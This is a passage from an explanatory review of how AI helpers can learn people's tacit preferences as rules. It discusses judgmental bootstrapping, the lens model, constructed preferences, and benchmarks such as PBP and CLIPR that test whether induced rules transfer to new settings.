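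Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles can remove this judgement. However long the list, someone must decide what each principle requires in a particular case and which comes first. That decision may come from a tie-breaking procedure or an annotator's instructions, and nobody can recover it from the final choices alone. The argument is convincing for interpreting rules but less so for combining them, because once the votes are recorded, a program can apply a published formula that anyone can inspect.

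*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to score chatbot answers against a checklist. A program can add up the items with fixed weights, or a language model can read the items and their importance and give a single score. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), checklist systems typically give every item the same weight, even though models judge some qualities, such as length, more reliably than others, such as tone. A helper trying to learn one person's tacit weighing would instead fit the weights, priorities or trees to that person's choices.

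In Clifford and colleagues' experiment, the learned procedures were easier to inspect than a language model but did no better than counting. The single decision tree was the least accurate executor with both sets of rules. With ICAI+ rules, it made the same prediction as the most accurate applicable rule on 95.5% of pairs, so it had learned little more than an order of priority among the rules.

The researchers explain this with a proof. A branch of a tree can safely end in "choose A" only after more than half of the rules have voted for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could reverse the result. Each branch therefore covers few combinations of votes, and a tree that reproduces majority vote over d rules, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints. For 29 rules, that is 16,384. A tree that follows a fixed order of priority needs only 59, even allowing for rules that don't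 apply. A tree small enough to read is therefore likely to resemble a priority list, even if the person weighed many small considerations.

A sum of many small trees avoids this limit, and it did about as well as majority vote. But with the original rules, its accuracy fell from 68.8% on the training choices to 61.3% on new ones, so much of the weighing it had learned didn't generalize. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports a similar result for checklists. When the criteria and the judgements on each criterion stayed the same, neither weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved accuracy.

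These results might differ for one person. PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena pool the choices of many people. If some of them put accuracy before brevity and others do the reverse, their priorities partly cancel out, and a simple count may be hard to improve on. One person might weigh such qualities more consistently, but few people would supply the hundreds of choices these experiments used for training.

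With fewer choices, the helper could use disagreement between executors to decide when to ask. Clifford and colleagues suggest that people review the examples on which executors disagree. The apricots are one such example, because majority vote and the most accurate rule give different answers.

The woman may not have an answer either. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities that can conflict, with no settled way to trade them off. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers may be torn, while someone asked the same about an old sandwich and a plastic bag may not care. A forced choice records a firm preference in both cases. In simulations, a program needed considerably fewer questions to learn preferences accurately when people could report that they were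 undecided. The woman couldn't report that in a demonstration, because she had to put the apricots somewhere. If she was torn, a program that learns weights from that evening will treat her choice as a settled preference.

Flanigan and Si also describe priorities about a whole pattern of decisions, such as not harming one group disproportionately. The woman might want a mixture of fruit on the table. Whether the apricots belong in the bowl would then depend on what is already there, which no weighting of her three rules could express.

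## How much of a person's judgement the rules capture

Once the helper has rules about the woman's fruit and a way to turn them into decisions, it can measure the rules' fidelity on new choices she makes. Researchers can also test the method that produced the rules by giving it the choices of someone whose preference they already know, usually a simulated person, and checking whether it recovers that preference. The woman could read the rules and say whether she agrees with them. Or the helper could follow the rules for a month, and she could see how the decisions turn out, for example how much fruit goes off.

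A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anyone who follows a rule that perfectly predicts what the neighbour does will still let half the peaches rot. Shah and colleagues' best predictor of behaviour learned almost nothing about preferences.

### Models that outperform the person they copy

For decades, psychologists have fitted simple formulas to people's judgements and compared the formulas' fidelity with the quality of the decisions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviews this work. In one of the earliest studies, from 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and Hughes fitted a formula to their ratings. The formula had high fidelity, meaning it matched the experts' ratings closely, but it correlated only weakly with the actual yield because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

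To build such a model, a researcher collects a person's judgements of many cases and describes each case by a few numbers, called cues. Suppose the neighbour guesses how sweet the peaches at the market will be, and the helper records each guess along with the peach's colour, softness and price. Linear regression then finds the weights that come closest to reproducing his guesses:

guess = a + b₁ × colour + b₂ × softness + b₃ × price

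The helper never tastes a peach and builds the formula entirely from the man's guesses. In most studies, formulas built this way were still more accurate than the people they copied. Researchers call the technique judgmental bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself up by one's own bootstraps.

Around 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. He fitted a model to each clinician's judgements of 123 patients and tested it on 738 others. For 79% of the clinicians, the model was more accurate than the clinician.

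Robyn Dawes did something similar with the committee that admitted psychology doctoral students at the University of Oregon. His formula used a few measures, such as grades and test scores, and its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the committee's ratings of 384 applicants. The committee admitted none of the applicants the formula ranked in the bottom 55%. A year later, Dawes looked at how well 19 of the admitted students were doing. The formula's scores correlated about twice as strongly with their success as the committee's ratings did. The sample was small, though, and the committee had rated all 19 students highly, so its ratings could do little to distinguish the better ones from the worse.

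The usual explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. The neighbour may guess low because he is in a hurry, or because the last peach disappointed him. These lapses don't vary with the cues, so the regression leaves most of them out, and the formula applies his usual weights every time.

Armstrong found 11 studies that compared models with experts directly. The models were more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In the study where they were less accurate, interviewers for the Israeli army rated how likely conscripts were to succeed. The correlation with later disciplinary offences was 0.230 for the interviewers' ratings and 0.216 for their models' ratings. The interviewers had rated independent conscripts higher, although there is no obvious reason why independence would prevent offences, and the models included this mistake in every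 prediction.

The result can also depend on how a researcher prepares the cues. In a study of bankruptcy, Libby concluded that experts predicted better than models of the experts' judgement, which were more accurate in only 23% of the comparisons. The cues were badly skewed, with a few extreme values. When Goldberg rescaled them and repeated the analysis, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

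Good decisions are weak evidence that a rule contains the tacit part of someone's judgement, because a model can improve on a judge without capturing how the judge weighs things. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reanalysed data from four studies, giving every cue the same weight. These formulas did better than the models fitted to the judges, even though they needed only a list of cues and the direction in which each one counts. In one of the studies, six people had learned to judge the value of ellipses that varied in size, shape and colour. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true value, while models fitted to their judgements and formulas built from the weights they said they used both reached 0.89.

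### The lens model

The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when a copy will beat the original. It treats the person's judgement and the true outcome as two things that the same cues can predict. The helper fits one linear formula to the neighbour's guesses and another to the actual sweetness of the same peaches. The lens model equation then breaks down his accuracy:

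r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Each term is a correlation.

- r_a, called achievement, is the correlation between his guesses and the actual sweetness.
- R_e is the correlation between the actual sweetness and the formula fitted to it. It shows how predictable sweetness is from these cues.
- R_s is the correlation between his guesses and the formula fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if he weighs the cues roughly as they deserve.
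- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, meaning the part of his guesses and the part of the actual sweetness that the formulas leave unexplained.

The first term of the equation is what he achieves through the cues in the helper's notes, and the second is what he achieves in other ways. Suppose he also smells the peaches, but the notes don't record smell. He guesses higher for a fragrant peach than his formula predicts, and the peach is also sweeter than its colour, softness and price would predict. The two errors rise and fall together, so C is positive. If he guesses high only because he is in a good mood, the errors are unrelated and C is about zero.

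If the helper replaces the man with his formula, the guesses follow the formula exactly. R_s becomes 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and achievement is G·R_e. Suppose G, R_e and R_s are all 0.8. The formula then achieves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while the man achieves

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 + C × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.512 + 0.36C

If C is 0.1, he achieves 0.55, and the helper should use the formula. If C is 0.6, he achieves 0.73, because his sense of smell is worth more than the formula's consistency. They are equally good when C is about 0.36. In general, the formula does better when

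C < [G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] × √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

In this example, the formula matches the man's judgements equally closely (R_s is 0.8) whether he has a good nose or changeable moods, so only C shows whether the formula left out knowledge or noise.

The 2007 version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth) collected these figures for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgements. Its averages were close to the peach example, with G at 0.81, R_e at 0.79, R_s at 0.80 and C at 0.05. People achieved 0.55 on average, and their formulas would have achieved 0.64. The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks.

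These averages suggest that most of what a linear formula leaves out is noise, but C is low partly because of the kinds of tasks in the collection. Most were laboratory experiments, and many of the papers on those experiments did not report C. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the missing values, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had produced the data. If an experimenter calculates the outcome from the displayed cues and then adds random error, no other knowledge can help participants predict it.

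C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts, compared with 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was also higher when people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when they were given the values (0.03). The formulas had a smaller advantage with experts and when people found or assessed the cues themselves, but still did better on average in every group that Karelaia and Hogarth examined. Their estimates don't come from tests on new cases, which they say a proper comparison would need. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their results.

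In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded more modestly that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Bootstrapping can still fail badly in unusual cases, such as Paul Meehl's example of a broken leg. A formula for betting on horses that has no cue for injuries may pick a horse with a broken leg, even though anyone at the track can see that it won't win. Armstrong reports that no researcher had found this to be a serious problem in practice.

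C also misses some regular habits. Suppose the neighbour always guesses low for peaches with a leaf attached, and leaves have nothing to do with sweetness. A complete account of his judgement would include this habit, but it adds nothing to C because it doesn't make his guesses more accurate. The formula also can't express some combinations of cues, such as paying attention to price only when the peaches are soft. Someone who follows a complicated rule perfectly can have a low R_s, even though researchers often call R_s the judge's consistency.

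### Preferences with no right answer

The neighbour's guesses about sweetness can be right or wrong, as could the diagnoses in the soybean study. If the woman simply likes to see apples in a bowl, there is no outcome to check her judgement against, so R_e, G and C have no values and only fidelity can be measured. Camerer thought bootstrapping was safe to use when information about the outcome is missing or vague, but that applies only if there is an outcome to be right about. A formula that removes the woman's inconsistencies might be removing her slips, or it might be removing changes of mood that she would want a helper to respect.

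Fidelity is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people repeat their own choices. Libby showed his experts some of the bankruptcy cases twice, and they gave the same answer 89% of the time. Suppose the woman is equally consistent when she chooses between the bowl and the fridge. If she has a 6% chance of departing from her usual choice in every case, the best possible rule will predict 94% of her choices. If she always makes the same choice in 78% of cases and chooses at random in the rest, the best possible rule will predict only 89%. A rule that is right 85% of the time then captures most of what any rule could.

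Clifford and colleagues' constitutions reproduced about 65% of choices, but unless the same people answer the same questions twice, we can't tell how much of the remaining 35% was predictable. Repeated answers can also mislead, because people may remember their earlier ones. Armstrong suggests waiting about a week before asking again.

Even high fidelity doesn't show that a rule has the right weights. Armstrong describes a study by Cook and Stewart that compared seven ways of finding out how much weight experts give each cue, such as asking them to divide 100 points among the cues. The formulas from all seven matched the experts' decisions about equally well. In New Zealand, a model of how judges sentenced sex offenders was about as accurate as a formula that weighted all the cues equally. This happens partly because cues often go together, so formulas with different weights agree about most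 cases.

### What tutors do and what they say they do

The outcomes of teaching are hard to measure, so researchers often have someone grade the teacher's decisions instead. Cho and colleagues did this to compare guidance based on expert tutors' behaviour with guidance based on the tutors' explanations. They used excerpts from maths lessons with children in their first five years of school. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and was followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given instead.

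Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 excerpts and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. One typical result had eight steps, including starting by acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead the pupil to the mistake. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write guidance without seeing any excerpts, and write guidance of exactly three steps based on the excerpts.

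In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each version of the guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the second, people who had never tutored maths each read one version and replied to five mistakes, with 85 to 99 people per version. GPT-4o graded all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and in the first experiment also for sounding human. The table compares the average grades with those of the experts' own replies to the same mistakes.

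| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies | Novices' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without excerpts | +0.39 | −0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with excerpts, in three steps | +0.58 | −0.46 |
| From GPT-4o, with excerpts, in any number of steps | +0.68 | +0.09 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the guidance that GPT-4o drew freely from the excerpts than with the guidance from the interviews, and the novices' replies scored 0.517 points higher. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's paradox.

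The comparison is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. The interview guidance lists ten strategies without specifying when to use each one, so it contains hardly any rules. When GPT-4o's findings had to fit into three steps, the resulting guidance was no longer significantly better than the interview guidance, which suggests that the format accounts for some of the difference.

The improvement was also mainly in tone. Compared with the interview guidance, the freely written guidance raised the grades of GPT-4o's replies by 0.448 for caring and 0.119 for sounding human. The gain of 0.170 for usefulness was not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in usefulness. Advice to open with an encouraging phrase such as "Good try" is easy to follow, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with one. Two sets of general tutoring tips from college and university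 websites did about as well overall as the guidance from the excerpts but scored lower for usefulness.

GPT-4o was partly grading its own work, because it had also written the guidance and, in the first experiment, the replies. As a check, eight people with maths tutoring experience graded 40 of the replies. The rank correlation between their grades and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. The main results of the first experiment also held when a model from another company graded the replies, and when two newer Claude models carried out every step. With an older, weaker Claude model, the guidance from the interviews did better than that from the excerpts.

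These results don't measure how faithfully the guidance captures the experts' judgement. GPT-4o's replies scored about as high as the experts' without any guidance, so a model can reach the experts' level on this scale without learning anything about them. With the guidance from the excerpts, its replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts'. If the guidance had captured the experts' judgement perfectly and GPT-4o had followed it perfectly, the scores would have been the same.

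The excerpts did contribute something, since guidance based on only one to three of them produced replies that scored around or below the experts' level. GPT-4o's replies also varied less in quality than the experts' did, so it may have benefited from consistency, as Goldberg's formulas did. To measure fidelity, the researchers would have to check whether the guidance predicts what an expert does next, such as drawing a picture or asking a question, though fidelity may not matter to a school that wants better tutoring.

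### Summaries that people endorse

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured fidelity and endorsement in the same experiments. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in various pairs, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth, humour and action for films, or privacy and moral integrity for moral dilemmas. A program then estimated from 20 of a person's choices how much each dimension mattered to them. 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and 449 chose between films.

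About a third of the people in each study only made choices. For them, the researchers tested how well the program predicted each choice from the other 19. The ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions through the numbers that described each option, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Because random directions are easy to beat, the researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options differ most, which a standard statistical method can find without any words. Across all the participants, the named dimensions did better than these directions on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, the names made the model readable but left its accuracy about the same.

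After each choice, everyone else saw three statements about what the program had inferred, such as "You aren't into action intensity". Some could keep or remove each statement, while others could move it to any of five levels, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program used these corrections to adjust its weights. At the end, each person compared two summaries of their preferences, one based on their choices and corrections and the other on their choices alone.

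The researchers calculated the effect of the corrections on accuracy with the program's settings from the experiment, and again with settings they tuned afterwards on other participants' data. The last column shows how strongly people preferred the corrected summary on a six-point scale, where a positive number favours it. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Choices and type of correction | Accuracy, original settings | Accuracy, tuned settings | Preference for corrected summary |
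|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +1.8 points | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +1.1 points* | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | +0.1 points* | −0.7 points* | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +0.5 points* | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

People who could keep or remove statements about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, although the corrections did not improve prediction under either set of settings. Under the original settings, which produced the summaries people read, the corrections did not measurably improve prediction for either films group, yet both films groups preferred the corrected summaries more strongly than the dilemmas groups did.

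People may like a summary better because they helped to write it, or because it sounds plausible. But the accuracy figures may also miss some of the improvement. Participants rated one prediction from each version of the program, usually for a pair of options on which the two versions disagreed. On average, all four groups rated the corrected version's prediction as more accurate, though one prediction per version is weak evidence about any individual.

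Low accuracy doesn't prove that a model has the wrong dimensions, either. Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran simulations in which each person cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions and chose with some randomness. The program therefore had the right dimensions and kind of formula, but from 20 choices it predicted only about 59% of left-out choices for dilemmas and 65% for films. A researcher who saw these figures with real people couldn't tell whether the dimensions were inadequate or the choices were too few and too noisy. Testing a method on known preferences helps separate these explanations.

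### Preferences that people construct while choosing

Experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in the early 1970s give reason to doubt that people always have a preference for rules to capture. They showed people pairs of bets of roughly equal value. One offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a lower chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this finding but confirmed it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no stored preference and instead work one out when asked, so different ways of asking lead to different answers.

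If this is true of the woman, a rule induced from her choices may describe something she made up on the spot. Tests on simulated people with known preferences would then be misleading, because those preferences are fixed by design. Her endorsement would also be suspect, because reading that she loves films with emotional depth may lead her to start choosing them. Participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments read statements like this between choices, so the statements could have influenced their later choices.

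But people can construct their preferences predictably. Most of the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found went in one direction, which they had predicted. A helper that has watched the woman choose can learn to predict her choices, even if she works out her preference afresh each time. Fidelity remains a meaningful test as long as she is asked for the new choices in the same way as the old ones.

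Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice, so choices that look unstable at first settle as a task becomes familiar. Few people have much practice in pricing bets, whereas the woman has put away fruit for years. His argument is a reasonable defence of learning from household or professional routines, but a weaker one for rare decisions such as which home to rent. Experience doesn't always help, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

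When two ways of asking give opposite answers, there may be no fact about which option the person prefers. The helper can still record how each question was asked. If the woman picks peaches over cherries at the market but would pay more for the cherries, a rule learned from her picks can be right about which fruit to buy her but wrong about how much to spend.

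## Transfer to new tasks and settings

Suppose the woman who washes her apples rents a holiday cottage and takes the helper along. The fridge is in a different corner, the fruit bowl is on a windowsill, and the light comes from the other side. A helper that had only learned to copy her movements would have to work out which of them still made sense. With the skin rule, it only has to find the bowl and the fridge, because the condition that decides where the fruit goes doesn't depend on the room.

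Xu and colleagues describe a case from their household benchmark, Preference-based Planning (PBP). In three recordings, someone puts oranges, an apple, a banana and a strawberry on a bed, a DVD and a pen on tables, a sandwich on a countertop and a textbook on a bookshelf. The models were then given a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3, a small model, put all three on the bed. GPT-4.1 put the fruit there and left the pencil alone. Llama 3 had learned to put things on the bed, but not that this applied only to fruit. Since hardly anyone keeps fruit on a bed, GPT-4.1 probably learned that restriction from the recordings rather than from common sense.

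A rule can only work in a new setting if its terms can describe what is there. The skin rule doesn't cover the bread and eggs the woman buys at the village shop. If the cottage has no fruit bowl, the helper also needs to know why she used one. A plate on the table would do if she likes to see the fruit, but a cupboard would do if she only wants it out of the fridge.

The condition in the rule also has to be one of the person's reasons, not an accident of the examples. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A model that uses only colour predicts all of these preferences correctly, but it chooses the small box when the small one is red and the large one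 is blue.

Putting the preference into words doesn't protect against this. "Choose the red box" can be applied in another room as easily as "choose the large box", and it will be wrong there too. The woman's kitchen may have the same problem. If it is cool all year, coolness could be one of her reasons for using the bowl, and in a hot cottage in August she might want everything in the fridge. Hwang and colleagues deal with such cases by having people give a reason with each choice, which demonstrations alone don't provide. This made the learned scores up to 1.5 times as accurate when the test conditions changed.

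### The same preference in another room

PBP contains 5,000 test problems, set in 50 simulated homes, offices and shops with more than 3,000 objects. Of its 290 preferences, 135 are about placement or handling, 80 about ordering and 75 about single actions. The main experiments leave out the preferences about single actions.

Some models received the demonstrations as video, and others, including GPT-5.5, received a text version that listed the objects in each scene and every action. The table gives the average edit distance between GPT-5.5's plans and the correct ones.

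| What GPT-5.5 did | Placement | Ordering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned directly from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 | 14.00 |
| Stated the preference, then planned | 2.41 | 12.48 | 7.45 |
| Planned from the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 4.96 |

The correct plans averaged about 16 steps for placement tasks and 36 for ordering tasks. GPT-5.5 made almost no placement errors when it was given the true preference, so nearly all of its placement error when it had to infer the preference came from misjudging what the person wanted. On ordering tasks, most of the error remained even with the true preference, so planning a long job was itself difficult.

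In InTU, Xu and colleagues' two-stage method, the model thinks about the person's preference and also writes it down. To separate the effects of thinking and writing, they told two models to work out the preference silently and output only a plan. This reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's error from 16.6 to 10.1, while writing the preference down first reduced it to 8.2 (8.4 in the main results). Llama 3's error fell from 23.3 to 18.7 with silent reasoning and to 17.6 with the preference written down. So roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from telling the models to look for a preference. Writing it down helped mainly with ordering. On placement, it made little difference to Gemini, and Llama 3 did slightly better without it.

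The researchers also checked whether models named the right preference. GPT-5.5 did so in 50% of cases without the demonstrations and 85% with them. The demonstrations helped much more with ordering (from 19% to 78%) than with placement (from 82% to 92%), so the model learned little about placement from watching the person. Many of the preferences are conventional, such as keeping clothes in the bedroom or toys in a box. The prompt also listed all the possible preferences and told the model to choose one. The helper in the kitchen has no such list and would have to come up with the skin rule itself.

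The list also guarantees that the vocabulary can express the correct rule, because a program generated each demonstration by following a preference from that list. The demonstrations therefore contained no mistakes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the data are synthetic and that people's habits may vary in ways the labels don't capture. They also gave the models the relevant demonstrations, whereas a real helper would have to find three useful ones among months of recordings.

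*Learning Tacit Human Preferences from Demonstrations by Inducing Rules* measured the effect of a change of scene by comparing tests in the same room and with the same objects as the demonstrations to tests that had only the preference in common with the demonstrations.

| Preferences named correctly | Placement, same room | Placement, new scene | Ordering, same room | Ordering, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
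| GPT-5.5 (text) | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro (text) | 95.2% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 65.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% | 52.1% |
| EILEV (video) | 46.9% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (video) | 33.3% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 lost 2.5 points on placement and 8.9 on ordering. Gemini lost about 2.5 points on placement and 16.1 on ordering. Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference put into words no longer depends on how the room looks, while models that learn from video partly tie the preference to the room in the video.

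The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating a rule, because every model in it stated one. Instead, the table compares reading about a scene with watching it. The text models never had to deal with lighting, camera angles or unfamiliar furniture, because their input identified each object and described what the person did with it. Even so, the pattern is uneven, since EILEV and LLaVA-NeXT lost fewer points on ordering than GPT-5.5 did, though they started with lower scores.

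The claim that rules carry over better than imitation is plausible, but PBP has not yet tested it. A direct test would compare models that state the preference with models that don't, in both the familiar room and a new one. The planning results cover only new scenes, where most models did clearly better when they stated the preference. Without matching figures for the familiar room, it is unclear whether stating the preference helps more when the scene changes.

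### Rules from conversation, revised in use

A helper could also get its rules by asking about the kinds of choices it expects to face. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a program that does this and then revises the rules as it works.

1. CLIPR starts with 10 or 11 sample requests and the possible responses to each, but not the responses the user would prefer. A language model looks for ways in which the responses differ that the user hasn't yet commented on, such as hot and cold drinks.
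2. It asks the user about one of these differences. It repeats this until it judges that it knows enough or has used up its questions, usually ten.
3. It writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold".
4. It applies the rules to new requests in batches. The user accepts each decision or names the one she wanted.
5. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, a model decides whether to examine the failures, whether to ask the user about them, and whether her answer calls for new rules.
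6. CLIPR tries any new rules on the requests it has handled since the last revision, and adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones.

A drop counts as unexpected when

average accuracy − latest accuracy > α × standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation cover all batches so far and α is usually 1.5. Suppose the helper gets 90%, 80%, 90%, 80% and then 60% of its decisions right. The average is 80% and the standard deviation is about 11 points. The latest batch is 20 points below average, which is more than 1.5 × 11 = 16.5, so the helper looks into it. Rules that had been equally poor all along would not trigger this test, although CLIPR always reviews its first batch.

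The check in step 6 limits the damage from a single misleading answer. Suppose that on the first hot afternoon at the cottage, the woman says she wants her fruit cold. A model might replace the skin rule with "all fruit goes in the fridge". The helper tests this rule on its record from home, gets the apples and pears wrong, and keeps the old rule. "In hot weather, all fruit goes in the fridge" would pass because it doesn't change the decisions made in the cool kitchen. The check therefore favours exceptions that name the new setting, which a helper needs when it moves between settings. But if the woman had changed her mind, her old choices would count against the correct revision. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same while CLIPR is in use.

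When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR still adopted 8 of the 33 resulting revisions, and the check raised accuracy only a little. In other tests, CLIPR started with no rules or with rules opposite to the user's preferences. Its feedback loop significantly improved accuracy in both cases.

The main evaluation used three sets of problems. In AmbiK, a kitchen robot gets requests that more than one object or action would satisfy. In Housekeep, a robot picks one of eight places for a misplaced object. In Mobile Manipulation, it chooses which soda or snack to fetch. The comparison included TidyBot, which summarises examples into rules; CIPHER, which infers preferences from corrections; and GATE, which asks open-ended questions and then decides from the transcript, without writing rules. The figures are averages over four language models.

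| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR: rules from questions | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| TidyBot: rules summarised from examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Examples with answers, no rules | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| CIPHER, better version | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| GATE: questions, no rules | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

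CLIPR beat TidyBot by 8 to 36 points, but CLIPR could ask the user questions, while TidyBot learned from examples. CLIPR could also learn from feedback during the test, which TidyBot could not. The gap was largest in Mobile Manipulation, where the user's preferences were rankings, such as Coke first, then Pepsi, Sprite and orange soda. The user can give a whole ranking in one answer, whereas eleven examples can reveal only a few of the comparisons in such rankings. That is probably why neither method that learned from examples did better there than a model that knew nothing about the user. The results show that asking can help a lot, but they provide little evidence of how well rules induced from demonstrations would transfer.

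In these tests, a language model stood in for the user and answered CLIPR's questions from a fixed profile. For AmbiK, the researchers wrote 57 preferences, such as choosing ceramic plates over plastic ones. For Housekeep, they built one profile from the place that the most annotators had accepted for each kind of object. The preferences in this combined profile may not follow any general rule, so knowing that pans go in the top cabinet may not help predict where the kettle goes. This could help explain why CLIPR was right less than half the time. Hyk and Saisubramanian say that the tests show whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profile resembles anyone's preferences.

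They also had each language model use rules that the others had written. Many of these rules worked about as well as the model's own, and some worked better. The results varied with the dataset and the pair of models, as expected, since models interpret the same rule differently. Still, a household that replaced its robot's language model might be able to keep the existing rules.

### New cases in the CLIPR user study

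In a further study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER. With CLIPR and GATE, they answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. The researchers then tested each method on 14 cases similar to the sample requests and 41 new ones. The new cases involved unfamiliar objects, social occasions or diets, and some had nothing to do with kitchens. But they all depended on the same seven preferences, such as for hot or cold drinks.

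| Method | Familiar cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |

All three methods did better on the new cases than on the familiar ones, so the new cases were evidently no harder, and the first row does not prove that the rules transferred perfectly. When the researchers ran the same cases with a simulated user, a model with no information about the user was right on 55.4% of the familiar cases and 78.7% of the new ones, so only about a fifth of the new cases required knowing anything about the person.

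Comparing CLIPR with GATE is more informative, because both learned from conversations but only CLIPR turned them into rules. CLIPR led by 14.5 points on the familiar cases and by 2 points on the new ones, where the difference was not statistically significant. If rules transferred better than a raw transcript, the lead should be larger on the new cases. Those cases were easy and left little room for a larger lead, so the study provides no evidence that rules transfer better, but it can't rule that out.

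All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, and participants found CLIPR less frustrating and less effort to use than the other two programs. However, the correct answers came from a preference profile the researchers had fixed in advance, so the accuracy figures don't show how well CLIPR learned each participant's own habits.

### Carrying over weights instead of rules

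Robotics researchers were working on the same problem before language models could write rules. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) wanted a robot to predict the order in which a worker would assemble a product, so that it could fetch the next part or tool. Because demonstrating the whole job for every product would be tedious, they had people demonstrate a short task and used those demonstrations to predict what the same people would do in a longer one.

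The two tasks had no actions in common, so the researchers described every action by features that make sense in any assembly job. Two features recorded whether an action used the same part or the same tool as the previous one. Four others recorded whether the person did physically or mentally demanding actions early or late. The researchers scored late effort by multiplying an action's effort by the share of the task already completed, so an action with an effort of 6 counts for 1.5 a quarter of the way through and 4.5 three-quarters of the way through. They scored early effort by multiplying by the share still to be done.

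Nineteen graduate students assembled a six-step practice model and a 17-step model aeroplane, and rated how much effort each action took. For each student, a program used inverse reinforcement learning to find weights for six features that explained the order of the student's actions in the practice task. It then used the same weights to predict each next action in the aeroplane task, and was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for picking at random from the available actions.

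When the researchers used random weights on the same six features, the predictions were right 82.8% of the time, so the students' own weights added less than four percentage points. Most of the accuracy came from the choice of features and the limits on the order of actions. The personal weights mattered more for the first action, which the program predicted correctly for 11 of the 19 students. There were three possible actions at that point, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

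Nemlekar and colleagues state two conditions for this kind of transfer. The features must capture everything that matters to the person, and the practice task must be varied enough to reveal the weights. They describe a student for whom each condition seems to have failed.

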